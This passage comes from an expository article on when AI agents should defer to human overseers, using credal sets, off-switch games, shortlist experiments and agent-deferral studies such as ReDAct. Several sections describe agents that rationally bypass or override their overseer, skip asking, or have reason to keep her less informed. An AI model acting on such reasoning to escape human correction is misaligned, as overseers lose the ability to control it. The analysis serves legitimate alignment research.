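They tested this in 1,000 simulated games. In each game, the robot received 30 noisy preferences and used four methods to estimate the utility function behind them. One method produced a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, and the robot using it never deferred. The other three tracked uncertainty with varying accuracy and led to similar decisions, including deferring. Each simulated human had one utility function, and the robot had one probability distribution, so the experiment supports representing uncertainty but doesn't test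 E-admissibility or maximality.

### People who can't compare the options

A person may also fail to answer clearly because she has several objectives and no fixed way of weighing them. Developers commonly train language models on human comparisons of two answers, and Benavoli and colleagues object that the people comparing them usually have to pick a winner. Suppose someone has two utility functions and combines them, when forced to choose, with a weight that varies a little each time. She may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. She is perfectly rational, but she looks error-prone to the robot, especially when her two utilities conflict. A robot that ignores uncertainty will therefore avoid her supervision.

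Their remedy is to let people say that they can't compare two options, and to have the robot learn several utility functions from those answers. In one example, 100 such choices were enough to recover two hidden utilities, except for their scales. The robot then discards an action only if another is better under maximality or a version of E-admissibility without mixtures. Benavoli and colleagues report that deferring to a rational human is never dominated in this setting. If the human makes random errors, deferring is always dominated when the robot has no uncertainty, and may or may not be dominated when the robot is uncertain. Where no action dominates, they say the robot "remains undecided" and takes no action.

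The result for rational humans needs a qualification. In the model, the human keeps the existing option unless the new one is better on both utilities, much as Bewley's inertia rule requires. Suppose a change to the grid software affects both cost and reliability. The change is equally likely to gain 10 points or lose 2 on each, and the two effects are independent.

| What happens | Expected gain on cost | Expected gain on reliability |
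|---|---|---|
| The robot makes the change | 4 | 4 |
| The human approves only if both gain | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The human approves if the total gain is positive | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Acting scores higher on both utilities than deferring to the inertia-bound human, so both rules reject deferral. Benavoli and colleagues' proof applies an inequality to each utility separately, which works only if the human's choice secures the larger value on both. That is impossible when one option is better on cost and the other on reliability. Their claim isn't true of expected values in general, though it is true of outcomes, because she never ends up with an option that is worse on both utilities than the one she turned down.

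Deferral becomes worthwhile again if the human adds up the gains, but adding them gives the two objectives equal weight. The robot's designers left the weights open, and the robot relies on her to supply them. If she is as undecided as the robot, asking her takes time and leaves the permissible set unchanged. The same would happen on the grid if the engineer knew no more about q than the agent does.

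### Answers that mislead

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Sven Neth (2025) argues that an AI agent unsure of people's preferences might still not defer to them, because it might not value learning and because their answers might mislead it. Neth illustrates both the original argument for deference and its limits with a robot, Rob, that may book an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice.

At first, Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Now suppose Rob is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45, or 40.5. Rob should still ask, but he gains only 0.5 by doing so.

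Alice might mishear the question, deceive herself or lie. If the probability of a misleading answer is ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. This falls below 40, eliminating the gain, once ε exceeds about 1.2%. A more confident Rob would stop asking at a lower error rate.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that in their basic game the human has no reason to lie, since the robot wants what she wants. They also describe an exception, in which a human who knows she will later make a mistaken choice could do better by misleading the robot beforehand. Neth's argument requires only that the robot can't rule out wrong answers, whether or not they are deliberate lies.

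On the grid, suppose the engineer is equally likely to misidentify the true hypothesis whichever one is true. If asking her does not itself reduce utility, the agent must ask as long as her error rate is below about 13%. Above that, A is also permissible. E-admissibility forbids asking when her error rate exceeds about 46%, but maximality still permits it at 55%, which is worse than chance.

An agent that only listened to such an engineer could do the opposite of what she said, but an agent that defers has to obey. Neth uses this distinction to explain why Rob can value information and still not defer. If Alice's answers were misleading 2% of the time, deferring would be worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then choosing freely would be worth exactly 40, because Rob would book regardless of her answer.

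An agent arguably shouldn't defer to someone it has good reason to think mistaken, and Neth accepts that Rob acts rationally by its own lights. But if Rob's initial probabilities are strange, it may confidently override someone who is right. Although the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying the objective correctly, they now have to specify those probabilities correctly. A credal set doesn't fully solve this problem, because whether the grid agent must ask depends on the lowest q the designers allow. Neth adds that even rare failures to defer matter if the agent can make irreversible changes.

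### Free advice that leaves an agent less sure

Learning something can widen a credal set, which philosophers call dilation. Take a fair coin and an unrelated event, such as rain in a distant city, whose probability r could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Someone who knows both outcomes tells you only whether they match, meaning heads with rain or tails without rain.

- Heads with rain has probability r/2, and tails without rain has probability (1 − r)/2, so a match has probability 1/2 whatever r is.
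- Given a match, the probability of heads is (r/2) ÷ (1/2) = r.
- Given a mismatch, the probability of heads is 1 − r.

You began with a probability of exactly 1/2 for heads, but whichever answer you hear, you end up with the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9.

Advice from someone of unknown reliability has the same effect. Suppose the grid engineers agree that q is exactly 1/2, and a contractor offers a free opinion on whether the proxy misses a harm. She is right with probability r, which could again be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Before she speaks, A is worth 2, B 1 and O 0, so both rules permit only A. Whatever she says, q could then be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and both rules permit all three actions.

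Should the agent listen to the human? Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of the choice made by an agent with one precise weighting. As Neth explains, this requires the agent to be certain that it will update its probabilities correctly and then maximise expected value, and the evidence must not change its options or their value. According to Neth, learning isn't always valuable under theories with imprecise probabilities. Under E-admissibility and maximality, the value of learning depends on whether the agent judges whole plans and on how it picks among permissible actions.

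If an agent judges whole plans, neither E-admissibility nor maximality can require it to refuse free evidence. For every action the agent could take at once, there is a plan to listen to the human and then take that action anyway, which has the same value under every weighting. So if the immediate action is permissible, the plan is too.

The rules don't always require the agent to listen, however. If r ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, both rules let it choose A at once, because the contractor's opinion is worthless if r is 1/2. If the whole range is at least 0.7, both rules require it to listen, because choosing A if she reports no harm and B if she reports harm is then worth at least 2.7, whereas choosing A at once is worth 2.

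The two rules disagree if the engineers admit only r = 0.1 and r = 0.9. Under each value, the best plan uses her opinion and is worth 4.2, so E-admissibility forbids the agent from ignoring her. But at 0.9 the best plan is to do what she suggests, and at 0.1 it is to do the opposite. No single plan is better than A under both values, so maximality lets the agent choose A without listening to her.

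An agent that makes one choice at a time has to predict what it will do after hearing her. Suppose it picks by Levi's security test. After either answer, A could be worth as little as −4.4 and B as little as −0.6, so the agent does nothing. Listening is therefore worth 0, while choosing A at once is worth 2 under every weighting. Both rules now forbid the agent to listen, and it would give up as much as 2 points to avoid hearing her opinion. Elga criticised maximin for the same fault, which this cautious way of picking reintroduces. An agent that picks by maximising expected value under one fixed weighting from its credal set avoids the problem, by Good's theorem.

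This difficulty arises with advisers whose reliability is in doubt, and an agent is more likely to meet advisers of that kind. An engineer who knows the true hypothesis doesn't create the difficulty, because her answer reduces the range to a single value.

Neth also gives reasons why an agent with precise probabilities might refuse free evidence. Exact updating can take too much computation to be practical, so real agents will only approximate it, and an advanced agent will realise that its updating could go wrong. If there is any chance of such a failure, then refusing free evidence is rational in some situation.

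### When the human and the agent know different things

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. An AI agent that has read a company's entire codebase will often know things that its overseer doesn't. Garber and colleagues study this case, still assuming that the human is rational and wants the same outcome as the agent, and that giving feedback takes no time or effort.

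In their main example, an agent has a program that deletes files. The human knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the agent knows whether the program is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the program is worth zero, and running it has these values:

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
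|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, the human can't tell whether it has legacy or modern code. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the program is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The expected value is then 1. The agent does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human answers as before, and the expected value rises to 7/4, the highest possible.

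Giving the agent a credal set doesn't restore deference. Suppose the agent has only a range of values for v, the probability of version 2.0. If the human's policy stays the same, running legacy code at once is worth 3 − 4v. Asking about it is worth −v, because she would refuse on version 1.0, where the code works, and approve on version 2.0, where it fails. Acting alone is therefore better for every v below 1. Bypassing the human is now better under every probability in the credal set, whereas asking was better under all of them in the original game.

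Garber and colleagues show that the agent can always defer if the human's observations include everything useful in its own, and need never defer if the reverse is true. Between these extremes, giving the human more information or the agent less can even make the agent defer less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, a human who knows only the first digit of her version number gets the best results if the agent always asks. If she learns the full number, the best policy is for the agent to run one kind of code without asking, and the expected value rises from 1 to 4/3.

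This is partly because asking is a signal. If the agent asks only about modern code, a human who knows its policy can infer from a question that the code is modern. But the same kinds of backfire occur even if she ignores this signal. Giving her better information can then lower the expected value, which could give an agent a reason to keep her less informed.

Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that such differences in belief also undermine their guarantees, and they leave the problem to future work. Letting the agent report everything it has observed would solve the problem within the game, because the agent could then always defer without loss. A limited channel is less reliable, and Garber and colleagues construct cases in which allowing the agent one extra message changes its best policy from always asking to almost never asking. A coding agent's full record of what it has read and tried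 is usually too long for an engineer to check, so the agent will have to send her a summary.

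## Experiments with narrowed choices and deferral

An agent that can't show its overseer everything it knows can still give her a shortlist of actions and let her choose. Researchers have tested this kind of arrangement with people and in simulations, but most of the systems tested build the shortlist from scores or a coverage guarantee rather than from E-admissibility or maximality.

### Prediction sets

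A classifier normally gives one label per case, such as a diagnosis for a scan. Conformal prediction produces a set of labels instead. The developer takes cases with known labels that were not used in training and finds a cut-off on the classifier's scores that keeps the correct label in, say, 95% of them. For new cases of the same kind, the set of labels that pass the cut-off contains the correct label about 95% of the time, a percentage called the set's coverage.

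*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier studies, from 2023 and 2024, in which experts had to pick a label from a set like this. The experts were more accurate than either they or the classifier were alone. They also didn't have to judge when to trust the classifier, which is the hard part of using ordinary advice, because the system varied how many labels they could choose from.

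An expert who must choose from the set can't give the right answer when the set omits it, even if she knows it, so her accuracy can't exceed the set's coverage. A 95% coverage guarantee is an average over cases. If coverage is 80% on a rare disease and about 97% on everything else, a specialist who would recognise the rare disease 90% of the time on her own does worse on it with the system.

E-admissibility and maximality instead guarantee that the permissible set contains the best prediction under the true probabilities, provided the credal set contains those probabilities. Carranza Alarcón and Nguyen (2022) point this out in *Skeptical inferences in multi-label ranking with sets of probabilities*. That prediction is a reasonable choice given the probabilities, but it can still turn out to be wrong. If a patient has exactly a 70% chance of being healthy and all errors are equally bad, both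 rules return "healthy" alone and are wrong for 30% of such patients. A set with 95% coverage for these patients would usually have to include both labels.

Carranza Alarcón and Nguyen apply both rules to the task of ranking labels by relevance, such as the tags on a song. Even four tags have 24 possible rankings, so comparing every pair of rankings quickly becomes impractical. They prove that comparing two rankings under maximality only requires checking the pairs of tags that the rankings put in a different order. For example, the rankings 1, 3, 4, 2 and 2, 1, 3, 4 differ only in where they put tag 2. The first beats the second if, under every admitted distribution, the probabilities that tags 1, 3 and 4 are relevant add up to more than three times the probability that tag 2 is. The same calculation settles five more comparisons, with tags 1, 3 and 4 in some other order. The paper is purely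 theoretical, so it doesn't show whether people choose better from sets built this way.

### The wildfire game

In their 2025 experiment, Straitouri and colleagues extended the idea from single labels to a series of actions. They recruited 1,600 people through the online research platform Prolific, and each played ten rounds of a game about a fire in a forest of 100 tiles arranged in a grid. At each step, the player puts out the fire on one burning tile, while fire can spread from burning tiles to their neighbours, more easily where the trees are dense. A burning tile left alone burns out after three steps. The round ends when nothing is burning, and the player's score is the number of healthy tiles left.

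The AI in the experiment is a neural network that learned the game over 150,000 simulated rounds. It gives each burning tile a value that estimates how well the rest of the round will go if the player chooses it. The system rescales these values so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The player may choose any burning tile whose value is within ε of the best, and the screen fades the others. At ε = 0 she can do little except carry out the AI's choice, and at ε = 1 she can choose any burning tile. The system also adds a small random boost to every value except the best, so that the average result changes smoothly with ε.

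With ε at its best value, players scored 29.65% better than unaided players and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The researchers measured performance by the number of tiles that caught fire, with slightly less weight on later steps, so the first figure means roughly 30% fewer tiles lost. The gain over the AI is small, about one tile per round if the AI typically lost 40. But it is surprising that letting players choose improved the result at all, because the AI was already much better than the unaided players. The differences were statistically significant in rounds with ε between 0.08 and 0.12 (p = 0.01).

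A well-tuned system of this kind can't do worse on average than either the person or the AI, because ε = 1 leaves everything to the person and ε = 0 leaves almost everything to the AI. Finding the best value in between is harder. Straitouri and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player tries different machines to find the one with the highest average payout. Each value of ε is a machine, and each round of the game is one try.

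1. Split the range from 0 to 1 into two halves and try the midpoint of each several times.
2. Discard any interval whose average result is clearly worse than the best one.
3. Split the remaining intervals in half and try their midpoints more often than before.
4. Continue until the budget of tries runs out, then return the midpoint with the best average.

This works because, as the researchers prove, nearby values of ε give similar average results. When they ran the algorithm on results from the experiment, it found the best ε in fewer tries than a method that spread its tries evenly. However, one illustrated run allowed 30,000 tries, while people had played only 16,000 rounds in total. Collecting that many human decisions for every new task would be expensive for a company.

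So data can determine ε, unlike the pessimism weight, but only if there is a score that everyone accepts. In the game, more healthy trees are better, and the computer can count them. The engineers on the energy grid have no such score, because measured outages may not capture what the company wants. If they tuned ε to minimise outages, they would be optimising the proxy again, even with a person involved.

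The experiment also covers only one simple game, as Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge, and uses the same ε in every situation. They suggest that varying ε with the situation might work better, and that high-stakes uses would need additional safeguards.

### How a score-based shortlist differs from a permissible set

The grid example shows how much the two kinds of set can differ. Suppose the agent scores its actions at q = 0.5 and uses ε = 0.1, without the random boost. Option D again disables the protective shutdowns.

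| Action | Expected value at q = 0.5 | Rescaled, without D | Rescaled, with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (loosen everywhere) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B (loosen a few lines) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| O (do nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| D (disable the shutdowns) | −10 | – | 0 |

Adding D expands the shortlist from A alone to A and B, because D is so bad that the other actions look almost equally good by comparison. Under E-admissibility and maximality, adding an option can't make a rejected one permissible.

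However, the score-based shortlist leaves out D, which both rules permit when q ranges from 0.2 to 0.7. A shortlist built from a single weighting can't include an action that only other weightings favour. This protects the engineers if q = 0.5 is about right, but otherwise the shortlist may omit the action they need, with no sign that the agent was unsure.

### What an undecided answer is worth

The wildfire experiment judged a set by what people did with it. In tests of cautious classifiers, there is often no person to make the final choice, so the tester has to decide how much credit to give an undecided answer. A single correct label scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. A two-label answer that contains the correct label scores 0.5, 0.65 or 0.8, depending on the scoring rule. A score of 0.5 is the average result of picking one of the two labels at random, while 0.65 and 0.8 add extra credit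 for expressing doubt.

Which classifier wins can depend on the choice. Suppose two classifiers label 100 scans, and both get 54 of the 60 easy ones right. On the other 40, the ordinary classifier always gives one label and is right 24 times. The cautious one always gives two labels, and 38 of these pairs include the correct label.

| Credit for two labels | Cautious classifier | Ordinary classifier |
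|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73 | 78 |
| 0.65 | 78.7 | 78 |
| 0.8 | 84.4 | 78 |

The cautious classifier wins if the credit is above 24/38, or about 0.63. Nothing in the scans determines whether it should be.

The credit also determines when a classifier should hedge. If only two labels are possible, naming the likelier one is better than hedging whenever its probability exceeds the credit. With a credit of 0.8, a classifier should therefore name a single label only when it is at least 80% sure, and with a credit of 0.5 it never gains by hedging.

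This is equivalent to an older rule for abstaining, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces to a 1970 paper by Chow. Under that rule, an error has a penalty of 1 and abstaining has a fixed penalty below one half, so the classifier should answer only if its probability of being right is at least 1 minus the abstention penalty. With two possible labels, a credit of 0.8 is the same as an abstention penalty of 0.2.

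As with the pessimism weight, someone must choose this credit, and the choice can reverse the result. But when a person makes the final choice from the set, a tester can measure the credit. If doctors pick the right label 85% of the time from a pair that contains it, such a pair is worth 0.85, minus a deduction for the doctor's time. The same classifier may be worth more to a specialist than to a trainee, so no single credit suits every use.

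### Caution in a simulated hospital

Löhr and colleagues' experiments assign costs to actions instead of credit to labels. Their rule is a form of maximin, so it returns one action and leaves no choice for a person to make. Besides the driving task, they simulate a triage desk for patients who are healthy, have flu or have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The costs are as follows.

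| True condition | Send home | Treat for flu | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Flu | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Sepsis | 20 | 14 | 2 |

The classifier learns from 4,000 simulated patients. A quarter of those with sepsis look almost healthy. Another group has unusual symptoms, and the training data contain only about six of its roughly 120 septic patients, so these symptoms seem harmless.

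Löhr and colleagues count only the part of each cost above a threshold. They find each action's highest expected excess across the credal set and choose the action for which this is lowest. They calculate the threshold from held-out patients, using τ, the fraction of worst cases that the designer wants to guard against. The designer must set both τ and the likelihood cut-off α, which the credal set depends on. At τ = 1 the rule is ordinary maximin, and if α is also 1 it minimises expected cost under the best-fitting probabilities.

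An example shows how this differs from the set-valued rules. Suppose a patient doesn't have flu, and her chance of sepsis is between 5% and 40%. Sending her home has an expected loss between 1 and 8, and intensive care between 5.6 and 7.7. Sending her home is better when the chance of sepsis is below about 31%, and intensive care is better above that, so both rules permit both actions. They reject treating her for flu, which has a higher expected loss than sending her home throughout the range, so a doctor would have to choose between the two extremes. With a threshold of 6, Löhr and colleagues' rule chooses intensive care.

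In the simulation, the cautious method reduced the average cost of the worst cases to 6.7, compared with 10.2 for a classifier that minimised expected cost under its best estimate. But it raised the average cost over all patients from 1.63 to 1.97. If a cost of 20 fully reflects how bad it is to send a septic patient home, the ordinary classifier is better because its total cost is lower. The cautious method is better only if a few disasters are worse than the table implies, or if the hospital expects to see more unusual patients than the simulation contains.

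The cautious rule did much worse without good credal sets. When Löhr and colleagues applied it to the best estimate alone, or to credal sets built from disagreement among ten models, it sent nearly everyone to intensive care, and the average cost was about three times as high. The advantage of their own credal sets shrank when the training data included 30 of the unusual septic patients instead of six. The cost of the worst cases was then 6.49 for their method, 6.36 for the ten-model version and 7.4 for the ordinary classifier.

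The driving task involves a similar loss. The short route is worth 20.4 points on average and the detour 14, so the agent that never crashed gave up 6.4 points per drive. It took the detour because a few safe trips are only weak evidence that the crash probability is low. With a cut-off of 0.15, the credal set still includes crash probabilities of up to 21% per trip after eight trips through a hazard without a crash, and up to 9% after twenty. The true probability is 10%.

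Evaluating a classifier only on its worst cases can favour uninformative predictions. When Löhr and colleagues lowered α towards zero on images of tissue, the predictions approached equal probabilities for every label. These predictions did well in the worst cases but badly on average, so choosing α from the worst cases alone would produce a classifier that is no use to a doctor.

The weakness of credal sets built from disagreement between models also appeared when Löhr and colleagues trained classifiers on blood cells and then showed them other kinds of medical images. When a breast image was compared with a blood cell image, their method was less certain about the breast image in about 98% of cases. A method based on disagreement among ten models was less certain about the breast image in under 3% of cases, far worse than guessing. Löhr and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers doubt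 whether such tests measure the right sort of uncertainty. Still, if an agent used the second method's credal sets, its permissible set would tend to be smallest for the inputs it understood least.

### Language-model agents that defer to a larger model

The same question arises at every step for agents built on large language models, and one task can take dozens of steps. *ReDAct*, by Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), tests an agent that uses a small, cheap model by default and hands difficult steps to a larger one. No person is involved, and the larger model's decision is final.

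The small model first reasons about the situation and then proposes an action. The system measures how improbable each word of the proposal was under the small model. If the average improbability exceeds a threshold, the large model reasons from the beginning and chooses the action. Piatrashyn and colleagues checked this signal on 2,411 steps that another language model had marked as right or wrong. Uncertainty about the action separated right steps from wrong ones moderately well, with a score of about 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Uncertainty in the reasoning was less informative, with a score of about 0.6.

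They set the threshold by budgeting five calls to the large model per task and finding the value that would produce that number over 100 practice tasks. The threshold therefore reflects how much help the designer wants to allow, not whether help would change the result at a particular step.

The main test used 400 household tasks of at most 50 steps each in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The small model was Qwen3-80B and the large one was GPT-5.2.

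| Agent | Success rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Deferring at random steps | 77.0% | $14.15 |
| Deferring when uncertain | 80.8% | $16.25 |
| Large model alone | 78.3% | $45.21 |

The agent matched the large model at roughly a third of the cost by deferring about 15% of its steps. But deferring at random produced about 70% of the improvement. Deferring on this signal did 3.8 percentage points better than deferring at random, which isn't much more than the statistical uncertainty in the two figures, though it also beat random deferral with the other models reported. So most of the benefit came from having a better model take some of the steps, and less from choosing the right ones. In MiniGrid, a simpler test in which the agent has to find a key and open a door, an agent that deferred when uncertain succeeded 95% of the time, and the large model alone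 succeeded 99% of the time.

In ALFWorld the agent deferred mostly late in a task. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the small model grows more uncertain as it gets deeper into a failing attempt. That late in the task is a poor time to ask for help. Lin and colleagues stress that deferral helps most before an irreversible action, so the signal to defer should be early as well as accurate.

### Why one confidence number is not enough

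Lin and colleagues classified 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and agents, and tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. An agent's stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the current step number alone. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. Both findings count against having an agent defer whenever its stated confidence falls below a fixed threshold.

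Accurate confidence at each step isn't enough to work out how likely the whole task is to succeed, because that also depends on whether errors tend to occur together. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and has a 90% chance of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time. If the errors always occur together, it gets all ten right 90% of the time.

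Coverage guarantees also weaken over many steps. If each step's set has a 99% chance of containing the right action, the chance that at least one of 50 sets omits it could be as high as 50%. KnowNo, a 2023 system for robots, uses sets of this kind. It asks for help when a set contains too many plausible plans, much like an agent that asks whenever several actions are permissible.

Lin and colleagues describe a better criterion, under which an agent should intervene when the expected improvement outweighs the drawbacks of intervening. Two tasks can be equally likely to fail, but a brief question may rescue only one of them, so a threshold on risk wrongly treats them alike. The criterion also applies to the choice of question. Asking a person what she meant by an ambiguous instruction is useful because she can answer, but asking her for facts she doesn't know only takes up her time. The earlier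 calculation for the grid agent applied the same test. That test requires an estimate of how good the person's answers are, which a confidence score for the model can't provide.

### When people approve almost everything

Neither ReDAct nor the wildfire game tests how carefully a person reviews an agent's requests. In ReDAct, the large model takes over the step completely, and in the wildfire game, players have to choose a tile themselves. A coding agent usually sends a request that a person can approve with one click, and deferral is of little use if that person approves every request.

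For the grid agent, the value of asking depends on how often the engineer refuses. Suppose it asks before loosening every threshold (A), and she refuses only when the proxy misses a harm. Each refusal avoids a loss of 6 points. If she approves 95% of requests, asking gains an average of 0.3 points per request, before subtracting the penalty for using her time. If she approves every request, any penalty makes asking worse than not asking under every weighting, so both rules exclude it.

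An approval rate of 95% could mean that the proxy rarely misses a harm, or that the engineer rarely reads the requests. In the first case, the proxy might miss a harm 5% of the time and the engineer might catch every one, so the agent could safely ask less often. In the second, the proxy might miss a harm half the time, while the engineer reads one request in ten and approves the rest unread. The agent would then be doing harm in 45% of cases with her approval, and the remedy would be to get her to read the requests.

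The company can find out which is true by occasionally including requests it knows are harmful, without carrying them out, and counting how many she refuses. It could also replace the approval button with a shortlist that has no preselected action, as in the wildfire game. But players in that game took part for at most 20 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether an engineer who sees such lists every day would keep reading them or start choosing whatever is at the top.
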